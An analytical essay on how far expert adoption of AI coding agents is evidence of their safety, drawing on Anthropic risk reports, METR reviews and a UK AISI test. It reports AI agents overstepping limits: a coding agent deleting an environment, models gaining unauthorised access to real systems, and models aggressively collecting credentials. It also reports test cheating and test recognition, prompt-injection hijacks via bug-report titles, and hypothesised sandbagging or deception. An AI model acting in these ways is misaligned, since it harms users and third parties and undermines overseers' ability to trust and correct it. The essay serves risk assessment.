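The extra work AI creates can also shift from some employees to others. Nolan describes a 2025 survey by the internet company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. A junior engineer may therefore be sincerely enthusiastic about AI but overlook much of the extra work it creates.

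For 13 hours in mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business couldn't use a tool for calculating their costs. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's engineers had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called this a user error.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It said an engineering team had made an error, and the company's systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

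The published evidence doesn't settle how much AI contributed to the March outages. The first draft of a briefing note can be wrong, but a company that sells AI tools has a motive to change it even if it is right. In the December case, the two accounts are compatible. Orosz argues that an engineer is responsible for the permissions he gives an agent, just as he is responsible for lines he deletes himself. That is a reasonable view of blame, but a risk assessor also needs to know whether the outage would have happened if the engineer had done the work himself. If companies record every such case as user error, an agent can have a clean safety record even if its users have accidents.

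The outages led Amazon to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* describes data on 67,000 developers from November 2025 to February 2026, in which some companies had twice as many incidents affecting customers and others had half as many. An assessor therefore can't judge from uptake alone whether a particular company is using agents safely.

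### "It worked last time"

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in attacks on AI systems, thinks companies are repeating the mistake NASA made with the space shuttle's damaged seals. In a December 2025 essay, he applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI. Companies know that a language model can ignore its instructions, especially when an attacker has planted text for it to read. They let models take important actions anyway, and because nothing bad usually happens, they gradually relax their supervision. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

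In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, recommended the essay. He added that he had long wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

Their argument is strongest for prompt injection because, as on the early internet, a clean record may only mean that few attackers have tried. It is less convincing when applied to every programmer who bypasses permission prompts. Someone who runs an agent on a spare computer with no passwords on it may bypass the prompts because she has already limited the damage it can do.

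Events since then partly support Willison. On January 1, 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan reported a weakness to the makers of Cline, a popular coding agent. They used an AI system to sort bug reports, and an attacker could hijack it by putting instructions in a report's title. They fixed the weakness only after Khan published it five weeks later, and they failed to cancel all the credentials it had exposed. An attacker then released a version of Cline that also secretly installed OpenClaw. People downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours. OpenClaw isn't malicious, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have installed something much worse.

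Anthropic's auto mode partly answers Willison, because the company built in defences against prompt injection without waiting for the kind of disaster he described. Auto mode also fits Rehberger's prediction that vendors would remove human oversight. But Anthropic had planted dangerous commands and measured how often people and its automatic check caught them, which is far better evidence than a long run of sessions in which nothing went wrong. NASA's managers had no comparable evidence about launching in the cold.

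Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. In a comparable mode, 5.8% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent, although OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published the results. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to have the same result, there are effectively only 72 independent tests, and the limit is about 4%. The testers had designed their attacks to work against an older Claude model, but a determined criminal would adapt them to the current one.

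## How should AI risk assessors update on expert uptake of agents?

Some AI risk assessors already treat a model's record in use as evidence of its safety. The clearest examples come from reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model that writes code for an AI company, for instance, might quietly weaken the company's safety research.

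Anthropic (2025) judged this risk very low but not negligible in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. The company left out most of the evidence from after the model's release, although the public had been using Opus 4 for about three months when it finished the main draft. It wanted an argument that it could reuse for later models with similar abilities. An argument that depends on evidence from public use can't help anyone decide whether to release a new model, because that evidence doesn't exist yet.

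Anthropic made an exception for evidence about its testing methods. Its test results from after the release mostly matched those from before. The most worrying new finding was that Opus 4 could become too encouraging towards simulated users with delusions in long conversations. Anthropic reasoned that if its tests had predicted one model's behaviour well, they would probably work for similar models too.

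The evaluation organisation METR gave more weight to public use when it reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities.

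METR needed that reassurance because it had found two weaknesses in Anthropic's other evidence. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios in its safety tests, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to real work. The model had also cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long software tasks.

The evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was also weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. But five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

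Public use helps with both weaknesses. Real users put a model in real situations, and many people trying to get the most out of it may well discover abilities that 16 employees missed. Neither benefit depends on how much the users like the model. METR gave weight to the lack of incidents, and users mattered because their use created situations where incidents could have happened. A few weeks of use can rule out only problems that appear quickly and that somebody would recognise.

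### Borrowing an earlier model's record

Before releasing a model, a developer can use evidence from the deployment of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February did this for Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that people had used earlier models so widely that warning signs would probably have appeared if any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such goals either, because it resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability.

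Anthropic warned that this is "not a fully general form of argument". It works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs even though people were looking for them. After seeing confidential details of how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR thought the earlier model's behaviour might not give strong assurance about the later one, though it classed this as a minor issue.

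Someone also has to notice the warning signs. For more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits Claude Code made and the commands it ran for them. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. After automatic filtering, a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. METR recommended checking close to 100% of the actions.

A safety record can look cleaner than it is, because a serious event can go unnoticed in a company's own files for months. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real external system during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found out seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic therefore wrote its February report, and METR its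 March review, without knowing about the incident. Because it happened in testing, it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August again used experience with earlier models to argue that its newest ones were unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that had gone undetected. (A misaligned model acts in ways that its developers would reject if they fully understood them.) Anthropic acknowledged the limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, the argument also depends on the report's claim that models are unlikely to be able to hide misconduct from their overseers.

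How much a clean record lowers the probability that a model is dangerous depends on how likely oversight is to expose a dangerous model. Suppose a safe model always produces a clean record, and the initial chance that a model is dangerously misaligned is 10%. A clean record lowers that chance to about 1% if oversight would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if oversight would expose it 10% of the time.

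How much assessors should update also depends on the size of the step between models. Anthropic (2026) included experience with earlier models in its April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a large advance on Opus 4.6. In August, its most capable model was an internal one called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview. Experience with the previous model was therefore probably better evidence in August than in April.

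Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A handful of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations caused the change, and a great deal of ordinary use did not outweigh them.

### Is high-stakes adoption slow enough to be informative?

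In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because a system first has to prove reliable in less important work. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off long before anyone considers letting it run a factory.

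If this is how adoption works, high-stakes adoption is good evidence of safety. Suppose a hospital's trials would pass a hazardous system with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.5. Seeing the hospital adopt a system would lower an assessor's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 2%. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the trials, so an assessor who has already read their results should not update again on the adoption.

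But hospitals don't always wait for proof. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when University of Michigan researchers tested it independently in 2021 and found that it missed about two thirds of cases. This example supports the view that reliability is hard to achieve in medicine, but it also shows that hospitals can adopt a high-stakes tool before anyone outside the company has checked how well it works.

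AI companies adopt their own models much faster than hospitals adopt new tools. Anthropic's February report describes employees using Opus 4.6 in research, model training and security, sometimes without a human operator. According to the company's 2025 report, a new model usually becomes the default for employees after several days or weeks. Sabotage would do some of its worst damage inside an AI company, so caution among hospitals and governments should not reassure assessors much about this risk.

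Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that each new model mostly takes over work that earlier models already did. Anthropic's 2025 report supports this point. The company expected most new uses of Opus 4 to be larger versions of uses it had tried with earlier models. It also noted that Opus 4's unreliability limited how widely employees used it and what they let it do. Trust does seem to grow in steps here, but the steps are short, and a few weeks of good results is a much weaker test than a medical trial.

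### What present use may fail to reveal

A future model may be dangerous in a way that today's models are not, and experience with today's models would not reveal the problem. The most discussed possibility is a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. In its February report, Anthropic accepted that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months after release, but considered this very unlikely for current models because it expected to see clumsier failures first.

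Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They and Anthropic could both be right about current models and wrong about later ones. Their disagreement depends largely on whether the ability to deceive will develop gradually. If it does, millions of users are likely to run into clumsy attempts before any model becomes good at it, but if it develops quickly between two releases, users' experience with the earlier model gives no warning.

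METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised a related problem with evidence about a model's abilities. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then give it less access. METR disagreed because such a model might benefit from misleading researchers while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also thought Opus 4 could in theory do some misaligned reasoning without writing it out, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models.

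Some failures might also involve many agents at once. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that, apart from Anthropic's report on Mythos, AI companies had not explicitly discussed the risk of misalignment spreading while a model is in use. If agents pass messages to one another or share a memory, a problem that starts in one could reach others, and a programmer who runs one agent on her laptop learns nothing about that risk.

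### An update for each type of hazard

Assessors should use expert uptake to update their estimate for each hazard separately, rather than a single overall estimate of how dangerous agents are, because uptake is much stronger evidence against some hazards than others. The table starts with a 10% chance that agents have each hazard in a serious form and treats experts' adoption as a single observation. All of its probabilities are illustrative.

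| Type of hazard | Chance of adoption if the hazard exists | Chance of adoption if it does not | Chance of the hazard after seeing adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, visible losses to the user | 0.30 | 0.80 | 4.0% |
| External or delayed harm | 0.75 | 0.80 | 9.4% |
| Failures of future models | 0.79 | 0.80 | 9.9% |

Deleted files are a quick, visible loss, whereas bogus bug reports harm other people's projects and undiscovered security flaws cause harm later. Almost nobody has a reason to stop using a current model because of a failure that only future models would have.

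If the three hazards are independent, the chance that at least one is real is about 27% before accounting for experts' adoption and about 22% after. Someone who applied the 4% figure to agents in general would greatly underestimate the risk.

The next table changes one input at a time in the calculation for quick, visible losses.

| Change | Chance of the hazard after seeing adoption |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.0% |
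| Experts would adopt a hazardous agent with probability 0.1 | 1.4% |
| Experts would adopt a hazardous agent with probability 0.6 | 7.7% |
| Experts would adopt a safe agent with probability 0.6 | 5.3% |
| Experts would adopt a safe agent with probability 0.95 | 3.4% |
| 40% of experts have to use agents regardless | 6.8% |
| The initial chance is 5% | 1.9% |
| The initial chance is 20% | 8.6% |

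The risk estimate depends heavily on the chance that experts would adopt a hazardous agent, and less on the chance, within a plausible range, that they would adopt a safe one. An assessor can therefore improve the estimate most by finding out how experts reacted when an agent caused them losses.

The initial estimate matters even more for external, delayed and future harms, because adoption hardly changes it. An assessor who starts at 20% for external or delayed harm ends at 19%, and one who starts at 5% ends at 4.7%. The two assessors will need other evidence, such as security tests, to settle their disagreement.

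Treating correlated users as independent would distort the estimate more than any of these changes. If an assessor multiplied the likelihood ratios of 50 adopters in the external-harm case, the estimated chance of a hazard would fall from 10% to 0.4%. But if all 50 had relied on the same published tests, the correct figure could still be close to 9.4%.

Expert enthusiasm for agents may be a warning about one hazard. AI companies worry that agents could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of what they are building. Researchers are more likely to adopt an agent that can speed up their work that much. If they would adopt such an agent with probability 0.9 and a less capable one with probability 0.7, an assessor who put the chance of the hazard at 10% should raise it to 12.5% after seeing them adopt the agent.

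This possibility is not remote. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had counted impressions from the public use of Opus 4.6 as part of the evidence when it examined the same risk for that model. Public use was informative there because it helped show what the model could do.

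### A smaller chance of a hazard, but more expected harm

Adoption can make a hazard seem less likely while increasing the harm an assessor should expect. Suppose people run a million agent sessions a week, and there is a 10% chance that agents have a fault that destroys someone's work once in every 10,000 sessions. If the fault exists, it destroys work 100 times a week. Since the chance that it exists is 10%, the expected number is 10 a week.

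Experts then adopt agents, and the chance of the fault falls to 4% while use grows tenfold, to 10 million sessions a week. If the fault existed, it would now destroy work 1,000 times a week, so the expected number is 40. Expected harm has risen fourfold even though the technology looks safer. It would have stayed the same if use had grown by a factor of 2.5.

On these figures, the expected harm per session has fallen by 60%, so each person who runs an agent is better off. A programmer deciding whether to use an agent should consider that per-session harm. Regulators and insurers also have to consider the total harm across all sessions, though the benefits of agents grow with use too and may grow faster than the harm.

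Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to use. If the danger is that a single agent might leak a company's most sensitive data, the first thousand sessions with access to that data may add more risk than the next million without it. Harm could grow faster than use if businesses come to depend on the same model and it fails for all of them at once.

In its August report, Anthropic split each kind of misalignment risk into the chance that the problem occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Good experience with agents can justify a lower estimate of the chance that the problem occurs. But it also encourages people to give agents more access and less supervision, which raises both the potential harm and the share that safeguards would fail to prevent.

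Anthropic's 2025 report treated some kinds of adoption as a reason to revisit its conclusion that the risk was low. Its argument assumed, among other things, that no major government relied heavily on a Claude model for important decisions and that no other large AI developer used one at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give a misaligned model more opportunities for sabotage. METR objected in its March 2026 review that the Opus 4.6 report left out the assumption about other developers. Large AI developers are among the most sophisticated users, yet their adoption would have weakened Anthropic's argument.

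### What ordinary use would have shown about Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measured the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the model with internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

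Nine out of 43 is about 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 11% and 35%. Ordinary users would have had little chance of discovering this, because they seldom give an agent a hacking task and their version has safeguards that the test version lacked.

Suppose people run 10 million sessions a week, one in a million resembles AISI's test, and safeguards stop nine out of ten of those. That leaves one session a week. If the model misbehaves in a fifth of the remaining sessions and users report one case in ten, an assessor who relies on user reports will wait about 50 weeks on average for the first report. AISI needed only 43 runs. These inputs are guesses, but the wait would be long for a wide range of values.

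The 21% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI's test conditions were so unusual. A programmer whose agent has never misbehaved and a tester who saw it misbehave in nine runs may both be describing the same model accurately. An assessor should raise her estimate of how likely the model is to misbehave when it has a difficult goal, internet access and no safeguards, but she has much less reason to raise her estimate of the chance that it will delete a programmer's files.

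Ordinary users may see a milder form of the same tendency without recognising it as a warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the AISI incident and three others partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described this willingness in documents about earlier models. Its February report mentions that Opus 4.6 sometimes collected login credentials aggressively during internal use. Users may be pleased when an agent gets past an obstacle on its own, so the tendency could even make the agent more popular.

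Models may behave better when they recognise a test, a problem that ordinary use partly avoids. When AISI investigated the incident further, it found that newer Claude models misbehaved less often in the same scenario, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at recognising tests. Real use can help distinguish these explanations if someone examines what the agents did rather than waiting for complaints.

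### Observations that deserve more weight than user counts

Continued use after an incident is better evidence than early enthusiasm, because the users now know about the hazard. Suppose a publicised accident raises the estimated chance of a serious hazard from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that experts who are free to stop have a 40% chance of continuing if the hazard is serious and a 90% chance if it is not. If they continue, the estimate falls to 16%, which is still above the 10% before the accident.

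How people change their use of a technology can reveal more than whether they keep using it. After the July incident, AISI continued to test AI models but stopped giving them internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. An observer who recorded only that AISI still runs these tests would miss the decision that best shows how seriously it took the hazard.

Hazard specialists' choices deserve extra weight when the specialists explain them. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally but does not plan to release it. Its safety staff might consider the model dangerous, but Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 might also be too specialised to sell, or that Anthropic might not want to help others speed up their work. Without knowing the reason, an outsider can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

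Specialists can also draw on the same evidence as the people they are checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's August report and relies solely on the company's internal version of it. Such a review can expose bad reasoning, but it can't reveal an incident that Anthropic has not found. Assessors should therefore not count a developer's report and a review of that report as two independent investigations.

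**Incident rates need a relevant denominator.** After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Three of the four had come from an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet.

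| Runs counted | Number of runs | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | About 1 in 5 |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because they cover different models, tasks and kinds of misconduct. Anthropic also counted incidents, whereas AISI counted runs, and one incident may involve several runs. But the choice of denominator alone can make agents look thousands of times safer. The 481 million transcripts include a huge number in which a model had no way to reach an outside system, and those should not count as tests of whether it would break into one.

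A developer can't report such rates unless it tracks its incidents, which METR had recommended in October 2025. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its denominators and searching so widely, although Mowshowitz reasonably objects that the company noticed the first three incidents only when it reviewed old runs after events at OpenAI.

**Records should show whether safeguards were on.** An assessor needs sessions with normal safeguards to learn how a released product behaves, and sessions without them to learn what would happen if an attacker got past them. A total that mixes the two is hard to interpret, and the developer may not know which sessions belong to which group.

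The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off. Anthropic found no clear misuse, but it revised the favourable verdict it had given in February. The lack of clear misuse is weak evidence that the filters are unnecessary, since very few contractors are likely to have wanted a biological weapon.
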